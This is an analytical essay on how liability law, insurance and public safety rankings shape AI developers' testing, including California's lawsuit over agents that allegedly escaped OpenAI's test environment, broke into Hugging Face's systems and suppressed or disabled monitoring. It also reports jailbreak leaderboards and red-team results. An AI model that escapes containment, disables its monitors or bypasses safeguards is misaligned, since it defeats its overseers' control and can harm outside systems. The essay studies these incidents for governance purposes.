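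Courts also consider what other companies do, but a company can follow common practice and still be negligent. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Some captains who heard the radio forecasts took shelter, but these tugs had no working receivers. Their owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply them. Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He noted that a reliable receiver cost little, and held that courts, not the industry, decide what care requires.

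Developers that all relied on the same weak test could satisfy the EU code's definition of best practice and still all be negligent under *The T.J. Hooper*. Published research makes a finding of negligence more likely, because a paper is evidence that a method existed, roughly what it cost and how well it worked. After Anthropic published its results on weapons classifiers, for example, a rival could hardly claim that nobody knew how to build one.

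However, the receiver was cheap and proven. The trial judge had found that almost all coastal tugs carried one, and Hand relied partly on some owners having installed them. Failing to use a new alignment technique supported by one encouraging paper is a much weaker basis for a finding of negligence, since the developer can call experts to testify that the technique was unproven. The case therefore puts more pressure on the last developers to adopt a method than on the first. Courts also usually judge doctors by the customary practice of their profession, and AI developers might ask for similar treatment.

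European product law refers to research more directly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes producers of defective software strictly liable for injuries and some other losses. A producer can generally avoid liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In a 1997 case about the original directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of industry practice. A developer that ignored a published test capable of revealing a defect would have trouble using this defence.

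### When a test result becomes evidence

The tug owner could not use its captains' ignorance of the storm as an excuse, because they would have learned of it with a receiver. Courts also hold companies responsible for dangers they should have discovered. But a jury is likely to be harsher on a company that knew of a danger and did nothing, and the company's own test results are often the best proof of what it knew.

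Ford's crash tests on the Pinto showed that the fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions. After one such collision killed the driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger, the tests became central evidence in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (Viscusi, 2000) found that mock jurors did not treat a company more leniently for having analyzed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement.

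A developer that expects this may prefer not to test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. A $500,000 test would reveal the flaw and a $10 million repair would remove it. An unrepaired flaw has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs others $200 million. After an accident, the developer has a 30% chance of losing in court if it didn't test, and a 90% chance if it tested and ignored the result.

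| Developer's choice | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| Test, and repair any flaw | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Test, and ignore any flaw | $4.1 million | $4.5 million |

Testing and repairing is best for society, but the developer saves $1.3 million by not testing. It would test only if its chance of losing without a test rose above 62.5%. Courts can therefore correct the problem by treating a failure to test as a serious fault in itself, as Hand treated the missing radio, but only if someone shows that a suitable test was available.

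Disclosure rules can strengthen the temptation to avoid learning about risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares firms that must reveal what they learn about their products with firms that may keep quiet. Under negligence, firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold bad news. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule doesn't affect how much they learn, because they pay for the harm either way. SB 53 has this weakness because it requires disclosure without setting a minimum for testing. The EU code also requires testing, which leaves less room for deliberate ignorance.

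Cybersecurity offers direct evidence that fear of lawsuits affects what companies write down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that after a breach, companies often have lawyers direct the investigation so that its findings stay confidential in court. To protect that confidentiality, the lawyers may tell investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations. The company, its insurer and other companies then have less to learn from.

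The law offers some protection to companies that take new precautions after an accident. In California, a plaintiff generally cannot use those precautions to prove that the company had been negligent. Many American courts do not extend such protection to an investigation of what went wrong. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by strengthening its safeguards after an accident than by publishing a frank account of why the old ones failed.

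### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from its research environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI has acknowledged the intrusion, but no court has yet ruled on the state's allegations about its cause or on whether OpenAI broke the law.

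The state makes those allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," saying that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

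The suit rests on two laws much older than frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or comfort. Under either law, the Attorney General does not have to prove that a particular person lost money, which helps when the main concern is a worse accident that has not happened.

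The state does not bring a separate claim under SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Some of the allegations also resemble what SB 53 prohibits, since Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. The older laws help the state in practice because they let it ask for an order to change OpenAI's conduct, whereas SB 53 punishes breaches with a civil penalty. They also don't depend on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

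Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance and change its practices. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The penalties could be small or very large, because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation and judges have discretion over how to count violations. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The maximum would be $200,000 if a judge counted 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if the judge counted a million customers who saw a misleading statement. In a 2022 case about misleading marketing of pelvic implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual pieces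 of marketing.

The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes the safeguards used in its public models when it trains and experiments, that its isolated test environment was exploitable, and that it missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. The introduction to the complaint does not identify a published technique that OpenAI should have used. A judge could find that monitoring was inadequate if it missed an escape for days, without deciding which monitoring method was the best available.

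The allegation about removed safeguards is the most sensitive one for evaluation research. Testers need a version without refusals to bring out a model's full abilities, as the EU code expects. If a court treated removing refusals as a fault in itself, it would punish developers for using a stronger test. The state's better argument is that a developer that removes one protection must compensate with stronger isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's use of safeguards in its public products helps the state show that some protections were available and affordable, much as other tugs' use of radios did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

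Boone reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The point about other laboratories is partly an appeal to industry custom, which Hand's reasoning suggests won't be enough by itself. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor test models, or on written instructions to restrain them. A court could conclude from this that OpenAI behaved normally, or that the whole industry had lagged.

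Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups put the industry's practice directly at issue by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that autonomous attacks and similar losses of control have occurred at several of these companies. If a court heard evidence about all five, it could compare their precautions and ask why one company lacked a safeguard that another had. That would give each developer a reason to keep up with the others, though not necessarily to move ahead of them.

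The state also uses OpenAI's publications against it. According to Boone, Bonta cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. The figure of 80 incidents could have a similar effect, because better monitoring finds more incidents, so a company with poor monitoring can truthfully report fewer.

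But withholding information also carries legal risk. Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the judge treats the disclosures as evidence of good faith and penalises the alleged withholding, the case could encourage openness. But if the published findings mainly help the state prove that OpenAI knew of the danger, lawyers at other companies will probably advise against publishing similar ones.

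OpenAI faces many other claims. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public-interest group has sued, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued over other matters on a single day in October, in complaints with large identical passages. Florida's suit over ChatGPT includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A court that reached the negligence claim would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive personally liable, which could influence executives who don't mind the company paying a fine.

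OpenAI began its main safety reforms before California sued, so the suit cannot have prompted them, although the company may already have expected claims. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have changed its view of the risk, but it would also gain from a stricter statute if the rules were clearer than the standard a judge might apply, or if they imposed the same costs on its rivals.

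A trial could produce a detailed ruling on what safe testing requires, but cases like this often settle. A settlement could require specific measures, such as a certain form of isolation or monitoring. OpenAI would then be under a rule that prescribes its methods, and other developers might copy the measures to avoid being sued.

### Whether liability encourages new designs

Research on other products suggests that the amount of liability matters as much as its existence. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared the liability costs of American manufacturing firms in the early 1980s with the firms' research spending relative to sales and their introduction of new products. Higher liability costs went with more innovation at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. At the average level of liability in the sample,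 liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were responding to lawsuits over defective designs.

Both effects can occur. Suppose a product earns $20 million before liability costs, and a $5 million redesign would halve its expected liability.

| Expected liability without the redesign | Profit from the old design | Profit from the new design | Firm's best choice |
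|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $16 million | $13 million | Keep the old design |
| $16 million | $4 million | $7 million | Redesign |
| $40 million | −$20 million | −$5 million | Withdraw the product |

The firm redesigns the product only if its expected liability is between $10 million and $30 million. Below that range, the redesign costs more than it saves. Above it, even the safer version loses money, so the firm withdraws the product. Withdrawal is the right outcome if the product does more harm than good, but the public loses if courts overestimate the harm, or if many people benefit from the product in ways that earn the firm nothing.

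In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) found evidence of the encouraging effect by comparing American states that limited damages in malpractice suits with states that did not. The limits protected doctors and hospitals, but patenting of medical devices fell by roughly 15%, and fell most in the fields where malpractice claims were most common. A likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for devices that make procedures safer, and device makers respond to that demand. Patents of the highest and lowest quality showed no clear change, so the lost inventions were mostly of middling value. Hospitals and banks that expect to pay for an AI system's mistakes could similarly create demand for better tested models, even if the developer faced no claims.

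The same researchers found the discouraging effect in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022). Around 1990, patients with failed jaw and breast implants began suing the large companies that had supplied the materials, partly because an implant maker had gone bankrupt. The suppliers earned very little from implants, so several stopped selling to implant makers. Implant patenting then fell by about a third compared with other medical devices, while patenting of the materials did not change noticeably. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers from most such claims.

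Like these suppliers, a frontier developer provides something that other companies build into their products. But the model is its main business, so it is unlikely to give that up over one group of claims. It could more easily withdraw from uses that bring in little money and carry high risk, such as tools for biological research. Liability might then reduce a danger by removing a useful service rather than by improving safeguards. All three studies also measure research spending, new products or patents, which are imperfect evidence of safety. They support the idea that moderate exposure to liability encourages innovation, but nobody has established what counts as moderate for AI.

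### Stronger liability or protection from it

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for much stronger liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He objects to negligence liability partly because it depends on whether a plaintiff can identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take. For some risks from advanced AI, nobody may yet know an adequate precaution. Strict liability would give a developer a reason to invent one or to withhold the model. It would also give a reason to go beyond due care, which the threshold model of negligence does not.

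Strict liability alone cannot cover a disaster so large that no company could pay for it. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that come from the same kind of failure. Suppose a developer's system has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $100 million a year. It also has a 10% chance each year of a related accident that causes $50 million in harm. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages to each smaller accident, the developer would pay an average of $100 million a year in punitive damages, equal to the expected loss from the disaster.

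The Hugging Face incident shows why Weil wants this. Ordinary damages would cover the victims' losses from the intrusion, which may be small compared with the harm a similar escape could do to a hospital or a power grid. But to award more, a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The award in the example is also 20 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the harm. A developer could also focus on preventing the smaller accidents and leave the larger danger in place. To address this, Weil proposes higher awards where precautions against the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk.

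Dean Ball, a policy researcher, would reduce liability in exchange for private oversight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that choose to join. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless or deceitful. The government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations.

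Private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature, and developers might test more freely if an unfavourable result were less likely to end up in a lawsuit. But liability would give a certified developer little reason to do more than its certifier required, so whether it adopted stronger methods would depend on the certifier. Developers could also shop for the most lenient certifier, as they could with auditors. The threat of losing its licence would deter a certifier from being lenient only if the government could recognise lenient standards. The protection would not apply to a case like Hugging Face, where the developer lost control of its own agents.

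Weil and Ball differ mainly over whose judgement to trust. Weil expects a developer that has to pay for the harm it causes to find the right precautions itself, which works only if courts can trace the harm and the developer can pay. Ball expects expert bodies to identify good practice in advance. Ball's plan is more promising for misuse, where a victim may struggle to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model's help. The case for Weil's approach is stronger when a model escapes from a developer's own systems, because the cause is easier to trace.

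### What insurers might demand

An insurer that pays for a developer's accidents has an interest in the developer's safety methods. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion, and the chance of a claim for the full amount is 3% a year with ordinary isolation of test models and 1% with stronger isolation. Before the insurer's costs and profit, the annual premium would be $30 million with ordinary isolation and $10 million with stronger isolation. The developer would then gain from stronger isolation if it cost less than $20 million a year. If the insurer could not tell which kind of isolation a developer used and charged everyone $20 million, stronger isolation would not lower the developer's premium.

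Insurance can also make developers less careful because someone else pays for the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can leave part of the risk with the company, charge riskier companies more, monitor their conduct and refuse to cover those that don't meet a safety standard. Some insurers have paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information, which is close to minimal sufficient compliance.

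Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a product's customers. Customers can pressure a company by no longer buying an unreliable product, but outsiders have no such influence. He also says AI developers may spend too little on safety because they are competing for market share, their founders may be overconfident, and a developer that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. An insurer that covered all the developers could recover the cost of such research through fewer claims, whichever developer used the results.

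Trout doesn't expect this to happen on its own, because insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks he has in mind. He proposes a law that would require a few major developers to insure against them, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they jointly own. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, because the developer would then still bear the risk itself. He thinks a broad requirement to insure against routine harms would be worse. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

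The American nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up an institute that inspects and grades their plants, and their jointly owned insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Each operator has a reason to care about the others' safety because it shares the cost of their accidents. Frontier developers compete much more directly than nuclear operators do, and may not want rivals to learn about their unreleased models. A jointly owned insurer could also let a few companies agree on an easy standard, especially if none of them expected a claim soon.

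An insurer would have no long record of AI catastrophes to base its prices on, so it would have to judge evaluations and safeguards directly, as the AI Office does. But an insurer would lose its own money if it accepted a weak test, which gives it a reason to hire good evaluators and reward developers whose methods they trust. This incentive is weaker for very rare disasters, because an insurer that charges too little can appear profitable for decades. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw similarly cautious lessons from cybersecurity, where insurers have had far more claims to learn from.

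## Comparing developers with one another

An insurer or regulator that can't determine how safe a model is in absolute terms may still be able to show that the model is easier to misuse than a rival's. Several outside groups now publish such comparisons. Developers that do badly can be embarrassed into copying methods their rivals already use, but a developer that does well can conclude that it is doing more than it needs to. Unlike the firms in Shleifer's yardstick scheme, a developer that comes first in a safety ranking benefits only through its reputation.

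### Four models under the same attacks

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard based on how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Until then, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), developers had usually compared a model's safeguards only with those of its own predecessor.

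FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models, using several hundred thousand prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these domains.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreak found? | Estimated cost of finding one |
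|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | No | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | No | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Yes | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | Yes | $24 for cyberattacks, $58 for an attack that worked in every domain |

These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI left out attackers who learn from each refusal, and it held back some of its own attacks. Its co-founder, Adam Gleave, estimated in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that a determined expert could break the two stronger models within weeks.

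*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests that the US Government Accountability Office has since run on all four developers' chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each chatbot refused at first but eventually gave the testers information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. The office needed only a few conversations to succeed, whereas FAR.AI was looking for a method that an attacker could reuse across a whole domain. A model can therefore do well on the leaderboard and still give dangerous help to a persistent user.

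Gemini and Grok resisted attacks involving biology much better than attacks involving chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Gleave said this was because developers started with biology, their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and dangerous questions are easier to separate from ordinary ones in that field. A new safeguard also takes about a year to become reliable enough for a product.

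The EU duties had applied for almost a year by then, and the EU code covers chemical and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. If the law had been the main influence on these two developers, their protection would probably have been more even. The unevenness fits the sceptics' prediction that companies work on whatever others already ask about, although the technical difficulty of the other domains explains some of it. The Commission also could not fine anyone until a few days after FAR.AI published its results.

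### A floor made from rivals' defences

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that every frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks that at least one developer's safeguards already stop in a released product. The standard doesn't prescribe a method, so a developer can meet it with filters, better training or closer monitoring.

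A standard that follows the best performer makes it hard for a lagging developer to argue that a defence doesn't exist or would ruin its product. Developers with weak safeguards can't keep the standard low, as they could with best practice under the EU code. The American rule for new plants in areas with poor air also follows the best performer.

A regulator could use the list without inventing its own attacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments require the standard when they buy AI systems and use it to decide which models need the most testing. Researchers have already begun to connect the standard with European law. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which tests models for evidence relevant to the EU code, cited it within two months of the standard's publication.

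The standard requires nothing new of the leaders, however. Suppose that stopping every attack on the list costs $5 million a year. A lagging developer spends $1 million on safeguards, and a leader spends $12 million because it also wants to stop more skilled attackers. The standard gives the lagging developer a reason to spend another $4 million. But the leader gets no credit for the $7 million it spends beyond the required $5 million, and it could cut that extra spending and still pass.

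FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences improve. A leading developer could then gain from deploying a new defence, because adding it to the standard would raise its rivals' costs. But FAR.AI can add a defence only after somebody has deployed it, so the first developer to deploy it needs a reason other than meeting the standard. The standard also covers only misuse by customers, so a developer could pass while doing very little to find out whether its model deceives testers or might escape from a research network.

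Developers also disagree about which failures matter. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reported a serious universal jailbreak to one developer, it answered "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as its highest priority. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

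The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, has proposed a partial remedy: a scale for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A common scale would make it harder for a developer to dismiss a serious jailbreak. Its usefulness depends on who assigns the ratings, because a developer that rates its own failures can call a serious one minor.

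### What changed after the leaderboard

The developers promised little in response on the day of publication. In WIRED's *It's Frighteningly Easy to Jailbreak Some Frontier AI Models* (2026), Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that the company was constantly working to improve its safeguards. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment. OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) did not respond.

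Later tests by the security company F5 Labs suggest that xAI did improve. In July, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25, against 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. In its later, undated *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High scored 93.31 and came third. These scores don't show that the earlier leaderboard caused the improvement. F5 Labs used a different test, and xAI may have been responding to customers or to the start of EU enforcement, or carrying out work it had already planned.

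Google's newer model still trails OpenAI's. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical weapons. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini and 25% against GPT. Gemini may have improved since July, but we can't tell from these figures because Gray Swan and FAR.AI used different tests.

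An earlier comparison also had mixed effects. In 2025, FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people of extreme views. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had almost stopped complying on the most extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request and did worse than its predecessor, so publicity evidently doesn't make every lagging developer improve.

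The evidence of a developer fixing a fault is clearer when testers reported it privately before release. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how its team got past all the safeguards meant to block dangerous requests to GPT-5 as they came in. OpenAI dealt with the weakness before releasing the model. But it had invited the test, and a developer that invites attacks is probably more willing than most to act on the results.

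### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute compares companies more broadly. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
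- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domains. The table also includes scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier. A score of 4 corresponds to an A.

| Company | Summer 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade |
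|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic's score hardly changed in a year, while five of the six companies below it gained between 0.10 and 0.26 points. This is roughly what one would expect if comparison mostly helped lower-scoring companies. But the sixth, xAI, lost almost half its score, the other changes are small, and the institute added indicators and a panel member that year.

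The experts graded against absolute standards, which gives the index an advantage over a minimum standard based on existing defences. Anthropic came first with only a C+, and no company scored above a D+ for existential safety. A leader that cares about its grade therefore has room to improve even if no rival is close behind. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that its panel includes several experts who share its concerns. Other experts might have set lower standards, but this would affect the companies' grades more than their ranking.

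The institute also found that the four highest-scoring companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger levels. Reviewers accused them of moving the goalposts. The retreat is barely visible in their scores, which all rose over the year. An average over 37 indicators can hide the loss of an important commitment if a company improves in enough smaller ways.

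As deadlines under the American and EU laws approached, five companies published or expanded their safety frameworks. The institute still found that the texts sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who makes decisions. Earlier gradings of such frameworks had found similar gaps. Mistral, the only European company in the index, came last, and the institute's first recommendation was that it publish a full framework. Mistral's ranking is weak evidence about the effect of European law, because that law covers any company that offers such a model in Europe. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls.

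Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He cited responses from five companies as evidence that they care about the results. However, xAI did not respond, for the first time, so the company whose score fell most also supplied less information than before.

### Graded documents and tested models

The index and the leaderboard both put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI, but the gaps differ in size. In the index, Google DeepMind is only 0.27 points behind OpenAI. In FAR.AI's test, a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost at least 46 times as much to find as one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Alibaba Cloud, by contrast, has no published safety framework and received a D-, but its models did better on safety benchmarks than the reviewers expected.

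Some disagreement is natural because the index covers many things that no model test can measure, such as protection for whistleblowers. It includes some test results but relies mainly on public documents and what companies say about themselves. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and has to assume official reports are true. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use.

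When a grade is based on documents, a company can raise it by writing better ones. The Future of Life Institute's website lists ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Several would require real changes, such as tying safety thresholds to mandatory safeguards, but others mainly require publishing something. Since the index averages six domains equally, Google DeepMind could roughly catch up with OpenAI by raising its governance grade from a C- to a B+. That domain covers company structure and whistleblowing, so Google DeepMind could do this without making Gemini any harder to misuse. Better protection for whistleblowers would be worth having anyway, but a reader who saw only the overall score might think the model had become safer.

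Developers can also game tests of models, most crudely by making a model refuse everything. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a safety index that guards against this by also testing whether models answer harmless requests. If refusing harmful requests counts for two thirds of a score and answering harmless ones for one third, a model that refuses everything scores 67%, while one that handles 90% of both kinds correctly scores 90%.

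A subtler way is to train a model on the test's own questions, which is why Gray Swan keeps its questions private. FAR.AI gets the same benefit by holding back some attacks. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a test is fair. A developer that disputes a bad result can't easily show that the questions were unreasonable if nobody is allowed to see them.

Tests of models still give developers a better reason to adopt stronger safeguards, because a developer usually has to change its model or its filters to score better. The tests work best for dangers that an outsider can trigger through the public product. To assess what happens inside the company, such as how carefully it contains a research model, outsiders have to rely on documents, interviews or the company's own staff.

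### When a rival's weakness lowers the standard

Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

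Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that this would add little to the total risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government for regulation.

The case for these clauses is that safeguards prevent little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose everyone who wants a model's help with an attack can use one developer's unprotected model. Another developer's safeguards then stop nobody, but they still cost money and sometimes block honest users. A cautious developer that kept its safeguards could also lose customers to the careless one, and so have less influence over the industry.

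But some attackers may be unable to use the rival's model, or may find it less capable. If 30 of the 100 depend on the second developer's model, relaxing its safeguards could help all 30. The developer that wants to relax its safeguards also has to estimate this number, and it has a commercial reason to underestimate it. The condition could easily arise, since FAR.AI found that two leading developers sold models with much weaker protection than their rivals' models. But FAR.AI draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if determined attackers look for the weakest model, the weakest developers need to improve.

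OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival limits the damage. A developer that relaxes under this rule remains safer than the one it points to, so a series of such decisions can't take anyone below the level of the first careless company, though that level could be very low. The rule also doesn't cover the case where the careless company later improves, as xAI seems to have done. A developer that had relaxed in the meantime might then have the least safe model on the market.

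The same reasoning appears in the debate about pausing AI development. In early summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a slowdown, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three positions depended on several companies in different countries stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None promised to go first. Requiring a joint stop protects a careful company from losing to a reckless one, but it also allows every company to wait for the others. Anthropic made a small exception in November, when it decided to delay its next model by six weeks.

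### Models similar to ones already judged safe

The EU code instead lets a developer apply lighter requirements to a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, judged separately for each systemic risk. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on short tests of the relevant dangerous abilities. The developer must also have no reason to expect that the model could cause harm in new ways, or that differences in its design or safeguards increase the risk. Such a model does not need an outside evaluation for that risk.

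A reference model must either have gone through the code's full assessment or have been on the market before the code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes that developers know enough about their own models, but a developer will rarely know enough about a rival's model unless the rival has published it. Under this rule, developers therefore mostly compare their new models with their own earlier ones.

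It can save a lot of work. Suppose a developer releases one flagship model and five smaller versions in a year, and a full assessment takes 60 days of staff time. Fully assessing all six would take 360 days. If the smaller versions need only five days each, the total falls to 85. The developer could use some of the 275 days saved for a human uplift study of the flagship, where the danger is greatest. The rule doesn't reduce the work for a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors, so it shouldn't weaken the assessment of most new flagships.

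The exception for older models is harder to defend. A model from early 2025 can serve as a reference without passing the code's own assessment, provided the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer that never tested the model thoroughly may have no such grounds. It also has a reason not to apply a better test now, because if the test found a problem, the developer could lose the reference and the five smaller versions might need full assessments.

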